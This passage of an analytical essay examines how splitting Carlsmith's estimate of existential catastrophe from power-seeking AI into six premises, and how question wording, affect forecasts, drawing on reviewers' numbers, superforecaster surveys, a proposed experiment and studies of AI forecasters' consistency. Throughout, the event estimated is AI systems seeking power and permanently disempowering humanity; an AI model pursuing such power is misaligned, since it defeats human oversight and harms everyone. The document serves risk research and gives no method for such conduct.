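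Aschenbrenner thought the later steps failed to separate subtly misaligned AI from catastrophically misaligned AI. He put disempowerment at 20%, counting mostly the catastrophic cases, and then gave a 50% chance that disempowerment would be a catastrophe. If the 20% already excludes the milder cases, the 50% excludes them twice, and his total should be closer to 1% than 0.5%. This is the kind of structural error Soares feared, though correcting it would still leave the estimate far below Carlsmith's.

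The reviewers had also seen Carlsmith's numbers, which may have influenced theirs. Four of the eleven in the table gave the incentives premise the same 80% as he did, and Aschenbrenner adopted his figures for three premises. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, however, reported in the Alignment Newsletter that he had filled in the premises without looking at Carlsmith's numbers and got 3%. He then decided that his figure for high-impact failure was too low and raised his overall estimate to about 4%. His result suggests that a reader can get close to Carlsmith's 5% without copying it, but he used the same six premises, so any bias they cause could have lowered his answer too.

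### Soares's two totals

Soares is the only reviewer who publicly worked through both a short and a long version of the argument. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he got 77% from three premises and 69% from six, though the totals should have been equal. The gap is proportionally larger in the implied chance of avoiding this catastrophe, which rises by about a third, from 23% to 31%.

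Splitting one premise into three accounts for only half of the gap between Soares's two estimates. He gave 95% to the last premise of the short version, and 95%, 95% and 100% to the three that replace it in the long version, which multiply to 90%. The other half comes from alignment difficulty, which he put at 95% in the short version and 90% in the long one. The long-version figure assumes the preceding premise about incentives, but he was certain of that premise, so assuming it should not have changed his answer.

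Rounding could account for both halves. Suppose someone gives alignment difficulty a 92.5% chance and two of the later steps a 97.5% chance each. Rounding to the nearest 5% could turn 92.5% into 90% or 95%, and 97.5% into 95% or 100%, so she could give both sets of Soares's answers without changing her mind. His guess that the longer version would come out lower may also have influenced the numbers he chose for it. His arithmetic illustrates how small shortfalls accumulate, but it is a poor measure of the effect's size, even for him.

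### The superforecasters

A larger group used the premises in a project by Good Judgment Inc., which provides forecasts from superforecasters. Open Philanthropy supported the project with a $231,000 contract. In September 2022, 21 superforecasters, ten of them classed as AI experts, each answered the questionnaire alone. Good Judgment then posted the questions on a platform where the group could work as a team and challenge each other's views, and other superforecasters added forecasts. A last round of revisions followed in May 2023.

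| | Carlsmith, 2021 | Median in isolation, September 2022 | Median after discussion, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 67.5% | 80% |
| Incentives | 80% | 85% | 90% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 50% | 58% |
| High-impact failure | 65% | 30% | 25% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 13.5% | 5% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 76.5% | 40% |
| Product of the six figures | 5.1% | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| Stated total | 5% | 0.3% | 1% |

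The superforecasters gave the first three premises higher probabilities than Carlsmith did, and the rest much lower ones. Their final medians for the first four multiply to 10%, not far below his 14%, so they roughly agreed with him about the chance of a trillion-dollar disaster. They disagreed mainly about whether such a disaster would grow into permanent disempowerment, which Carlsmith gave a 40% chance and they gave 5%.

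A pull towards 50% cannot explain why their product is so low, because it would have raised their 5% for disempowerment by more than it lowered their high answers. Correcting for even a slight pull (λ = 0.05 in the earlier model) would roughly halve the product, to 0.1%. Weak conditioning could still have lowered the product.

Few people answered near the median for the last premise. In the first round, nine of the 20 who gave a single figure put it at 95% or more, and seven put it at 20% or less. Some of the low answers may reflect real doubt that human disempowerment would be so bad, a question Carlsmith regarded as largely philosophical or ethical. Others may come from people who forgot to assume the disempowerment had already happened. Replacing the final 40% with Carlsmith's 95% would raise the product from 0.2% to 0.5%.

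### Multiplying medians

The final medians for the six premises multiply to 0.2%, but the median stated total was 1%. A gap like this can appear even if every forecaster is perfectly consistent, so it doesn't by itself show that structural bias from the six steps made the risk seem five times too small.

Suppose two forecasters judge an argument with two premises. One gives the premises probabilities of 80% and 20%, and the other gives them 20% and 80%, so both get 16% when they multiply. A third forecaster then joins them.

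| Third forecaster's answers | Medians for the two premises | Product of the medians | Median of the three totals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% and 20% | 20% and 20% | 4% | 16% |
| 80% and 80% | 80% and 80% | 64% | 16% |

Everyone has multiplied correctly, but the product of the medians is four times too low in the first row and four times too high in the second. Each median can come from a different person, so the product may reflect a combination of beliefs that no one person holds.

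The first round shows how large this effect can be with real answers. Multiplying the medians for the six premises gives 0.9%. If we instead multiply each person's six answers first, for the 20 people who gave all six, the median product is 0.14%. The order of the two operations changes the result more than sixfold, with the same wording, steps and forecasters.

The gap also changed direction between rounds. In September, the product of the medians was three times the median stated total, but in May it was about a fifth of the median stated total. The fivefold gap in the final results is therefore very weak evidence that the six steps lowered anyone's estimate.

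### The question about multiplying

Good Judgment's questionnaire included one question that the earlier reviewers had not received. It described the multiple-stage fallacy, then asked the superforecasters whether multiplying their probabilities for the six premises gave a significantly different figure from the one they would have given directly, and if so, in which direction.

The public table of the superforecasters' probabilities has no column for their replies, but it allows an indirect count because it lists each person's stated total from the first round. Of the 18 people who gave a single figure, 13 gave one that matches the product of their six answers, apart from rounding. Four gave a higher total and one gave a lower total.

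| Superforecaster | Product of the six answers | Stated total |
|---|---|---|
| AI expert 4 | 0.007% | 5% |
| AI expert 9 | 0.4% | 15% |
| AI expert 10 | 0.005% | 0.1% |
| Non-expert 1 | 2.8% | 5% |
| Non-expert 6 | 16% | 12% |

The four-to-one split supports Soares less than it appears to, because three of the four cases have other likely explanations. AI expert 10 gave two sets of forecasts, for two definitions of strategic awareness, and Carlsmith averaged them. Multiplying averages can mislead in the same way as multiplying medians.

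AI experts 4 and 9 each gave the same figure for the total as for disempowerment. They may have read the question about disempowerment as asking for its overall probability, rather than its probability given the earlier premises. Multiplying that figure by their earlier answers would then count the earlier premises twice. Expert 9's answers can't all be right as worded, because the chance that all six premises are true can't be higher than the 10% this expert gave the last one.

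That leaves one person whose stated total was nearly twice the product and one whose total was a quarter below it. Across all 18 people, the median product was about 0.2% and the median stated total was about 0.25%. Working through the six premises may still have lowered both figures, since someone who has just multiplied six numbers has little reason to state a different total.

A full count of the replies would not fix the weakness in the added question. Respondents had to imagine what they would have said before doing a calculation they had already done. They also knew from the question which way the bias was supposed to run, which might have led some to report a higher direct estimate and others to defend their arithmetic.

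### A question without the six premises

In a second part of the project, the superforecasters estimated the risk without going through the premises. Assuming that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists by 2070, they estimated the probability that losing control of it will cause human extinction or drastically curtail humanity's potential by 2200. The median was 6%. They also gave AGI a 12% chance of existing by 2043, 40% by 2070 and 60% by 2100.

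Multiplying 40% by 6% gives a 2.4% chance that AGI arrives by 2070 and leads to catastrophe by 2200, compared with the 1% they gave for Carlsmith's argument. The figures are more comparable if both assume that the technology arrives. Dividing the 1% by their 80% estimate for the timelines premise gives about 1.3%, and the 6% is nearly five times as high. Both calculations are rough because they combine medians.

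Much of that difference could be legitimate, because the two questions cover different events. The AGI question allows an extra 130 years for the catastrophe. If AGI arrived in 2060, there would be 140 years for it to happen, compared with ten under Carlsmith's deadline. The AGI question also doesn't require strong incentives, a hard alignment problem or a trillion dollars of damage, so it includes some routes to catastrophe that Carlsmith's premises exclude.

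AGI may also be more dangerous than the weakest APS systems. The superforecasters evidently thought it harder to build, since they gave it a 40% chance of arriving by 2070, compared with 80% for APS systems. Carlsmith noted that the different definitions make these estimates compatible, but left open whether they justify such a large gap. The AGI question also specifies extinction and the loss of humanity's potential as the outcome, so someone who doubts that disempowerment would be a catastrophe could give a higher answer to this question without contradicting herself.

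To isolate the effect of splitting the question into steps, Good Judgment would have had to ask another group directly for the probability of the event that Carlsmith's six premises describe, with the same deadline and definitions.

### How far apart the premises put people

Disagreements about the premises change the estimate far more than any format effect visible in these results. Soares's 77% is more than three million times Thorstad's 0.00002%, while Soares's two versions differ by a factor of 1.1 and Kokotajlo's stated total is 1.5 times the product of his six probabilities. If the six-step structure had forced everyone towards the 1.6% that results from answering 50% on every premise, the reviewers could not have ended up so far apart.

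Thorstad's estimate is low mainly because of two premises. He gave alignment difficulty 0.1% and disempowerment 0.5%, while Carlsmith gave each 40%. Replacing those two answers with Carlsmith's raises Thorstad's total to 0.7%. Thorstad may also have set the last three premises too low by not fully assuming that alignment is difficult, which he thought very unlikely, but raising all three to 100% would only bring his total to 0.015%, the product of his first three answers.

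Changing the premise about timelines also has a large effect. The philosopher David Wallace gave this premise only 10%. AI progress has since made a figure close to 100% more reasonable, which would raise his product from 1.7% to about 17% if his other answers stayed the same. For Aschenbrenner, the same change gives a product of about 2%, but his other answers should probably rise too. He wrote that his longer timelines were an important part of his optimism about alignment, because he expected people to have much more experience and better tools by the time dangerous systems arrived.

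These differences cannot rule out a bias that everyone shares. If using six premises halved every estimate, the reviewers would still disagree by the same factor, so comparing their estimates would not reveal the bias. Doubling every estimate to correct for it would still leave Thorstad's below one in a million.

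## How to measure the two effects separately

The surveys of AI risk never compared positive with negative wording, and Good Judgment never compared an estimate built from Carlsmith's six premises with a single direct estimate of the same event. One experiment could make both comparisons if it varied wording and structure independently.

### Six versions of one question

The researchers first define a single event for all participants. Suppose they use Carlsmith's, in which AI systems that seek power in unintended ways permanently disempower nearly all of humanity by 2070, and this disempowerment is an existential catastrophe. They then randomly assign each participant to one of six groups.

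| Structure | Asked about the catastrophe | Asked about avoiding it |
|---|---|---|
| Whole estimate | How likely is this catastrophe? | How likely is humanity to avoid this catastrophe? |
| Steps to catastrophe | How likely is each of Carlsmith's premises to be true, if the earlier ones are? | How likely is each premise to be false, if the earlier ones are true? |
| Steps to survival | How likely is each of Soares's three conditions to fail, if the earlier ones hold? | How likely is each condition to hold, if the earlier ones do? |

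Questions in the right-hand column must be about avoiding this catastrophe, not about surviving until 2070, because humanity could avoid it and still be destroyed by a pandemic. Each participant sees only one version. A computer combines their answers without showing them the result, so they can't adjust the steps to reach a number they already had in mind. The researchers also tell participants that their question was chosen at random, so that they don't treat its wording as a hint about the danger.

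The versions with steps need a few more questions before they cover the same event as the whole estimate. Let A be the product of the six premises. Participants who estimate steps to catastrophe also give g, the chance that the catastrophe happens by any other route if at least one premise is false:

P = A + (1 − A) × g

Let B be the chance that all three of Soares's conditions hold. Participants who estimate steps to survival also give h, the chance of the catastrophe if all three hold, and k, its chance if at least one fails:

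P = B × h + (1 − B) × k

These extra questions use the same wording as the rest of the participant's version. A coherent person would arrive at the same P in any of the six groups. The researchers work out P for each person and convert it to log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance that the event happens divided by the chance that it doesn't:

L = ln(P / (1 − P))

On the log-odds scale, moving from 1% to 2% counts about as much as moving from 50% to 67%, because both roughly double the odds. An answer of 0% or 100% has no finite log-odds, so the researchers need to choose a limit in advance and move such answers to it. The limit should be tiny, because a limit of 1% would turn a 1 in 15 million chance of extinction into 1 in 100.

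The effects are differences between group averages:

Wording effect = average L when asked about the catastrophe − average L when asked about avoiding it

Structure effect = average L for a version with steps − average L for the whole estimate

Interaction = wording effect in a version with steps − wording effect in the whole estimate

The researchers calculate the wording effect separately for each structure. They calculate the structure effect separately for steps to catastrophe and steps to survival, averaging over the two wordings each time.

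Carlsmith and Soares worried about different effects, and both could be right. If people give low probabilities to claims of any kind, as Carlsmith suspected some readers do, the wording effect will be negative. If Soares is right about structure, splitting the question into steps to catastrophe will produce lower estimates than asking it whole, and splitting it into steps to survival will produce higher ones, whichever wording people see.

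Asking about other routes shows how much of a structure effect comes from the coverage gap. Suppose the whole estimate is 10%, the six premises multiply to 5.1%, and g is 3%. Adding the other routes raises 5.1% to 8.0%, which closes about two-thirds of the distance to 10% in log-odds. The remaining third must come from something else, such as weak conditioning or answers pulled towards 50%. This split is approximate, because people tend to give too little probability to whatever a list leaves out, as they did with the car that wouldn't start. The researchers could test for this by naming a few other routes for half the participants.

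### Why wording matters more when there are several steps

Suppose one wording multiplies the odds behind every answer by 1.5 and the other divides them by 1.5, so the odds under the two wordings differ by a factor of 1.5 × 1.5, or 2.25. This is a plausible size. In the American survey about living to 85 or dying by then, the odds of being alive implied by the two wordings differed by a factor of 2.6.

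| Estimate | Odds divided by 1.5 | No shift | Odds multiplied by 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole estimate | 3.5% | 5.1% | 7.5% |
| Carlsmith's three premises | 2.1% | 4.6% | 9.0% |
| Carlsmith's six premises | 2.0% | 5.1% | 11.2% |

The same shift in each answer moves the six-premise product much further than the whole estimate. If d is a small shift in the log-odds of every premise, the log-odds of the product shift by about:

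d × [(1 − p₁) + (1 − p₂) + … + (1 − pₙ)] / (1 − p₁p₂…pₙ)

For Carlsmith's numbers, the sum in square brackets is 2.15 and the denominator is 0.949, so the product moves about 2.3 times as far as a single estimate of the whole would. Each premise he put at 40% adds 0.60 to the sum, while the one at 95% adds only 0.05. Wording can therefore move the product most when an argument contains several doubtful steps, and adding steps that everyone considers nearly certain makes little difference.

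In log-odds, the wording effect in the table is 0.81 for the whole estimate and 1.85 for the product of the six premises, so the interaction is 1.04. This interaction comes entirely from the multiplication, since nobody in this example reacts more strongly to the wording of a premise than to the wording of the whole question. Before concluding that splitting a question into premises makes people more suggestible, researchers should measure the wording effect on each premise and calculate how large an interaction multiplying the premises would produce.

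Because of this interaction, an experiment with only one wording could give the wrong answer about structure. With only the wording that raises the odds, the researchers would have found 7.5% for the whole estimate and 11.2% for the steps, and concluded that steps raise the estimate. With only the other wording, they would have found 3.5% and 2.0%, and concluded that steps lower it. Averaging the two wordings in log-odds gives 5.1% for the whole estimate and 4.8% for the steps, which correctly shows almost no structure effect.

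Someone correcting a published forecast for its wording faces the same problem. If she takes a correction of 0.81 from a study of whole estimates and applies it to a six-step forecast, she will remove less than half of the wording effect.

The experiment would need many participants because people disagree so much about the risk. The products from ten of Carlsmith's eleven tabulated reviewers have a standard deviation of 2.1 in log-odds, and that leaves out Thorstad's extremely low answer. With that much variation, the researchers would need about 130 people per group, or nearly 800 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting an interaction of 1.04. AI Impacts recruited more than three times as many AI researchers for its 2023 survey.

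### Testing accuracy on questions that resolve

To learn which version is more accurate, researchers can use the same six groups for events whose outcomes will be known within about a year. A bill becoming law is a suitable event because it has to pass a committee and two chambers and then be signed. Defeating it may also take several steps, if its opponents have to stay united through a series of votes.

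The events should include rare ones, since a format that works well for even chances could fail for small risks. Testing rare events requires many questions. Suppose each event in a set has a 5% chance of happening, and people using steps estimate 2%. With 200 independent questions, about ten events would happen instead of the four those people expected. With 20 questions, the expected counts would be 1 and 0.4, which are too close to tell apart.

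Researchers usually score forecasts by their squared error, called the Brier score, which barely changes when the forecast for a rare event is too low. If events have a 5% chance of happening, forecasting 2% instead of 5% raises the average score by only 0.0009, although the forecast is too low by more than half. It is therefore better to compare the average forecast with how often the events happen.

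*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) proposes reciprocal scoring for questions that will take decades to resolve. Two teams of accurate forecasters each predict the other team's median answer, so they get feedback within days. This may reward careful thinking, but it can't expose a bias that comes from the format. If both teams work through the same six steps and the steps lower everyone's answers, a team scores best by predicting the lowered answer.

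### Whether dividing a question improves the answer

Most evidence on the accuracy of decomposition comes from estimates of quantities. In *Judgmental Decomposition* (MacGregor and Armstrong, 1994), 280 people estimated figures such as the number of car accidents in the United States each year. Some guessed the figure directly, and others estimated its parts, which the researchers then multiplied.

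| Quantity | Typical error when guessed directly | Typical error when estimated in parts |
|---|---|---|
| Car accidents per year | 93 times too high or low | 1.9 times |
| Bushels of wheat grown worldwide | 46 times | 6.9 times |
| Bank failures in 1993 | 10 times | 20 times |
| Argentine immigrants per year | 4.9 times | 47 times |

Estimating the parts and multiplying them was more accurate than estimating the total directly for five of the six quantities in the millions or above, but less accurate for three of the four small ones. For the Argentine immigrants, people were as unsure about each part as about the total, so multiplying compounded their errors. MacGregor and Armstrong warned that errors in the same direction are especially damaging. If each of six estimates is 20% too low, their product is 74% too low.

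MacGregor's *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation* (2001) reviewed 15 tests of decomposition. According to Green, Graefe and Armstrong (2010), in *Forecasting Principles*, the review found that decomposition reduced error by 42% when uncertainty was high. It advises people to use the method only if they can estimate the parts more accurately or confidently than the whole, and to try several ways of dividing the problem.

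Existential risk is uncertain enough to qualify for decomposition, but it is less clear that the parts are easier to estimate than the whole. Carlsmith's reviewers disagreed by a factor of hundreds about alignment difficulty alone.

In *Divide and conquer?*, Henrion, Fischer and Mullin (1993) asked people to give a range of possible values for various quantities, either directly or by dividing each quantity into parts. Some people used the researchers' parts and others chose their own. Neither method of division made the estimates significantly more accurate, but direct estimates tended to be too low, while estimates made with either method tended to be too high. A structure effect can therefore be large even when neither structure is more accurate, so the proposed experiment has to measure accuracy separately.

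*Conditioned Assessment of Subjective Probabilities* found that dividing a question helped graduate business students answer 32 general knowledge questions. Instead of judging a claim directly, some estimated its probability both if a related event had happened and if it hadn't, then combined the two. Their answers were more accurate and varied less when they repeated the questionnaire, apparently because combining several answers cancelled some random error. But this calculation has two protections that Carlsmith's product lacks. It is a weighted average, so an error in one conditional probability may offset an error in the other, and it has no coverage gap, because the related event either happens or doesn't.

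The forum post *There is Little Evidence on Question Decomposition* points out that few studies test anything like the method people use for AI risk, which is to multiply the probabilities of several steps leading to a yes-or-no event. It suggests that four forecasters could test the method with 70 forecasts in less than six hours. A test of that size might reveal a large difference on ordinary questions, but it would be far too small for events with a 5% chance.

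### What conditional trees add

The Forecasting Research Institute has divided the question of AI risk without multiplying a long series of probabilities. For *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), researchers interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters. They asked each for the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, then asked which earlier events would greatly change that estimate. The answers led to 75 forecasting questions, such as whether developers will have to spend more than $5 million disabling an AI that seeks power.

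Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was, and how high they would put the extinction risk if the event happened and if it didn't. An event scores highly if learning whether it happened is expected to change their estimates a lot, so a shocking event that almost certainly won't occur scores poorly. Among questions that resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions on forecasting sites.

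These answers can be checked for consistency. Suppose a forecaster gives a warning event a 20% chance, and puts the extinction risk at 15% if it happens and 4% if it doesn't. Her total should be 0.2 × 15% + 0.8 × 4%, or 6.2%. If she had given a total of 10%, at least one of her answers would have to change. The total includes extinction without the warning event, so the event doesn't have to be a necessary step.

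The study wasn't designed to measure wording or structure effects. Nobody received a survival version, and the interviewees gave their whole estimates before discussing earlier events. With eight people answering most questions, even a large effect would be hard to distinguish from differences between people. Conditional trees would be most useful in preparing the proposed experiment, because they can identify steps that people's estimates depend on. Some of the questions will also resolve in 2030, when the institute can see whether forecasters change their minds as they said they would.

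### Asking AI forecasters every version

A person who has estimated the risk of catastrophe will remember that estimate when asked about survival. Researchers can instead give all six versions to the same AI model, each in a new session with no memory of the others, and repeat each one as often as they like.

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) reported an early test that used pairs of opposite questions, such as whether anyone would be revived from cryonic preservation before 2200 and whether no one would. GPT-4 often gave inconsistent answers to such pairs. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) extended the method to ten rules of probability. It counted contradictions as failures if they were at least as serious as giving two rival parties a combined 110% chance of winning an election.

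| Check on OpenAI's o1-mini | Failures, questions from forecasting sites | Failures, questions based on news |
|---|---|---|
| An event and its negation add up to 100% | 58% | 52% |
| Two paraphrases get the same probability | 56% | 53% |
| Three steps multiply to the probability that all happen | 30% | 54% |

The model failed almost as often on paraphrases as on negations, so most of its contradictions on negations may have come from general instability rather than a tendency to favour or doubt whichever outcome the question named. A human experiment also needs a control group that sees a harmless paraphrase. Without one, researchers could mistake ordinary variation in people's answers for a framing effect.

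Among the forecasters that Paleka and colleagues tested, those with more contradictory conditional probabilities tended to be less accurate. The link was much weaker for contradictions between the probabilities of an event and its negation, and on one set of questions it was reversed. Adjusting a model's answers to make them consistent did not reliably improve its forecasts.

Newer models can be far more consistent. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, gave seven models problems with known answers, such as the chance that a factory will close according to several news sources. The models had to judge from a source's record whether it was careful. In one problem, the correct calculation is:

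0.258 × 11.4% + 0.742 × 37.4% = 30.7%

The first product covers the case where one newspaper is careful, and the second covers the case where it is careless. Potash asked for the whole estimate and each part in separate sessions. The whole estimates from GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 differed from the combined parts by less than two percentage points on average. Other models had larger gaps, but in different directions. Gemini 3.8 Flash's whole estimates tended to be lower than its combined parts, and Claude Haiku 5.5's tended to be higher.

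Potash also asked some questions in three neutral wordings. If the gap between the whole and the parts varies randomly with the wording, asking again and averaging the answers will shrink it. If the gap remains after averaging, the model's judgements really conflict. Separating random variation from real conflict would be just as useful with people. However, combining the parts did not reliably improve accuracy, since for every model the combined figure was closer to the truth in less than half of the cases.

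The results also depend on how researchers obtain a model's probabilities. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) measured how far Qwen3.8-27B's probabilities for an event and its negation were from summing to one, with zero as a perfect score. The model scored 0.122 when it wrote out its probabilities and 0.293 when researchers took them from its likelihood of starting its answer with a particular word. Other wording studies give models the probability instead of measuring their estimates. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026), for example, changes only how the sentence presents the probability, much like the experiments that labeled beef by its lean or fat content.

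Results are mixed on whether breaking an event into steps makes AI forecasts more accurate. Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, tested 38 prompts with four models on 100 questions that had since resolved. Telling the models to decompose the event made their Brier scores slightly worse, but the difference could easily be chance. The average forecast was 46.0%, compared with 45.3% for a plain question, so there was no sign of the downward pull that Soares feared. This is weak evidence about existential risk, because most of the forecasts were close to 50%. A prompt to update probabilities on evidence in a Bayesian way did significantly worse than the plain question.

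*Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) reports a significant improvement when AI forecasters researched subquestions first. The subquestions had to be informative about the main question, but they did not have to be necessary steps towards it. The system researched them two days later than the main questions, so more recent news may have contributed to the improvement.

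A model's list of steps may leave out what its forecast depends on. Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, had models forecast the same events many times and looked for the factual questions on which the forecasts disagreed. The models were poor at naming these questions in advance, and their lists overlapped with the disagreements less than randomly shuffled lists did. If a model's overall estimate differs from the product of the probabilities it gives each step, the steps may be about the wrong questions.

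None of this shows how people would respond. The models were probably trained on Carlsmith's report and may repeat his 5% in any format. They have no reputation to lose by sounding alarmist. People asked about living to 85 dwelt on that outcome, but a question about survival may not affect models in the same way. GPT-5, for instance, was far more consistent than Americans on the same election questions. Also, a thousand answers from one model represent only one forecaster.

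Good short-term results don't show which format suits existential risk either. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026) describes AI systems that roughly match the best human forecasters on questions about elections and wars, but notes that there is less evidence about long-term, strange events. It also reports three estimates of the chance that the rate of colds will halve by 2040. One AI system said 7%, explaining that a chain of requirements all had to succeed, another said 8.8%, and a human superforecaster said 5% to 10%. These estimates could agree and still be too low if all three came from multiplying probabilities along such a chain.

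### Checking a single published forecast

A reader can apply the same comparisons to one forecast, although her own answers aren't enough to prove what caused a difference. Suppose she reads Carlsmith's definition of the event before looking at his premises, and writes down 15% as her estimate of its overall probability. She then reads the premises and agrees with all six of his probabilities, which multiply to 5.1%.

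She starts by negating each premise and estimating the probability of the negation without looking at her earlier estimates. She gives a 25% chance that AI systems will not cause a trillion dollars of damage, although her 65% for the premise implies 35%. If she has negated the claim exactly, the difference is either a framing effect or ordinary variation. She can answer both questions again a week later. If the gap is still there, the wording is the more likely cause, and she has to decide which answer is better supported. If she settles on 70% for the premise, her product rises to 5.5%.

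Next she merges two neighbouring steps. Her estimates for high-impact failure and disempowerment multiply to 28%, but when she estimates them as a single event, she gives 40%. Either she had not fully imagined the trillion-dollar disaster when she estimated what would follow, or the merged question let her forget how much has to happen. To find out, she writes a short account of how the disaster came about and estimates disempowerment again. If that estimate rises from 40% to about 57%, weak conditioning explains the gap, and the product of all her steps becomes 7.9%. If it stays at 40%, she should distrust the merged figure.

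She can also split a step in two. If the new product is much lower than her original number, she may have overlooked a requirement, or she may be reluctant to give the new steps high enough probabilities. Adding a step she considers certain is a good test of this reluctance, because it should not change the product.

Then she builds the opposing case, listing what humanity needs in order to avoid the catastrophe. She gives a 25% chance that all her conditions hold. She thinks humanity has a 97% chance of avoiding the catastrophe if they all hold and 77% if any fails, which makes the risk 18%. This is more than twice her earlier estimate of 7.9%, and nearly all of it comes from futures in which a condition fails. She should ask whether the catastrophes in those futures follow Carlsmith's premises, because if they do, she has given the same events two different probabilities, and otherwise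 his premises omit a way the catastrophe could happen.

The premises leave out some routes to the catastrophe, so she estimates its chance if at least one premise is false. If that chance is 4%, the other routes add 3.7 percentage points, which brings her total to 11.6% and explains part of the difference without any contradiction.

Finally, she compares the 15% she wrote down at the beginning with the other two figures. It lies between the 11.6% from Carlsmith's steps and the 18% from the opposing case, and the differences are no larger than the day-to-day changes Carlsmith noticed in his own estimate. She could reasonably report a risk of 12% to 18%. If her initial estimate had been 50%, she would need to check whether she had been thinking of a broader event, such as people misusing AI, or had been influenced too much by one vivid story. If it had been 1%, she might have had a general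 reason for doubt that isn't included in any of the steps, such as the poor record of past predictions of doom, and she would need to decide how much that reason should lower the other figures.
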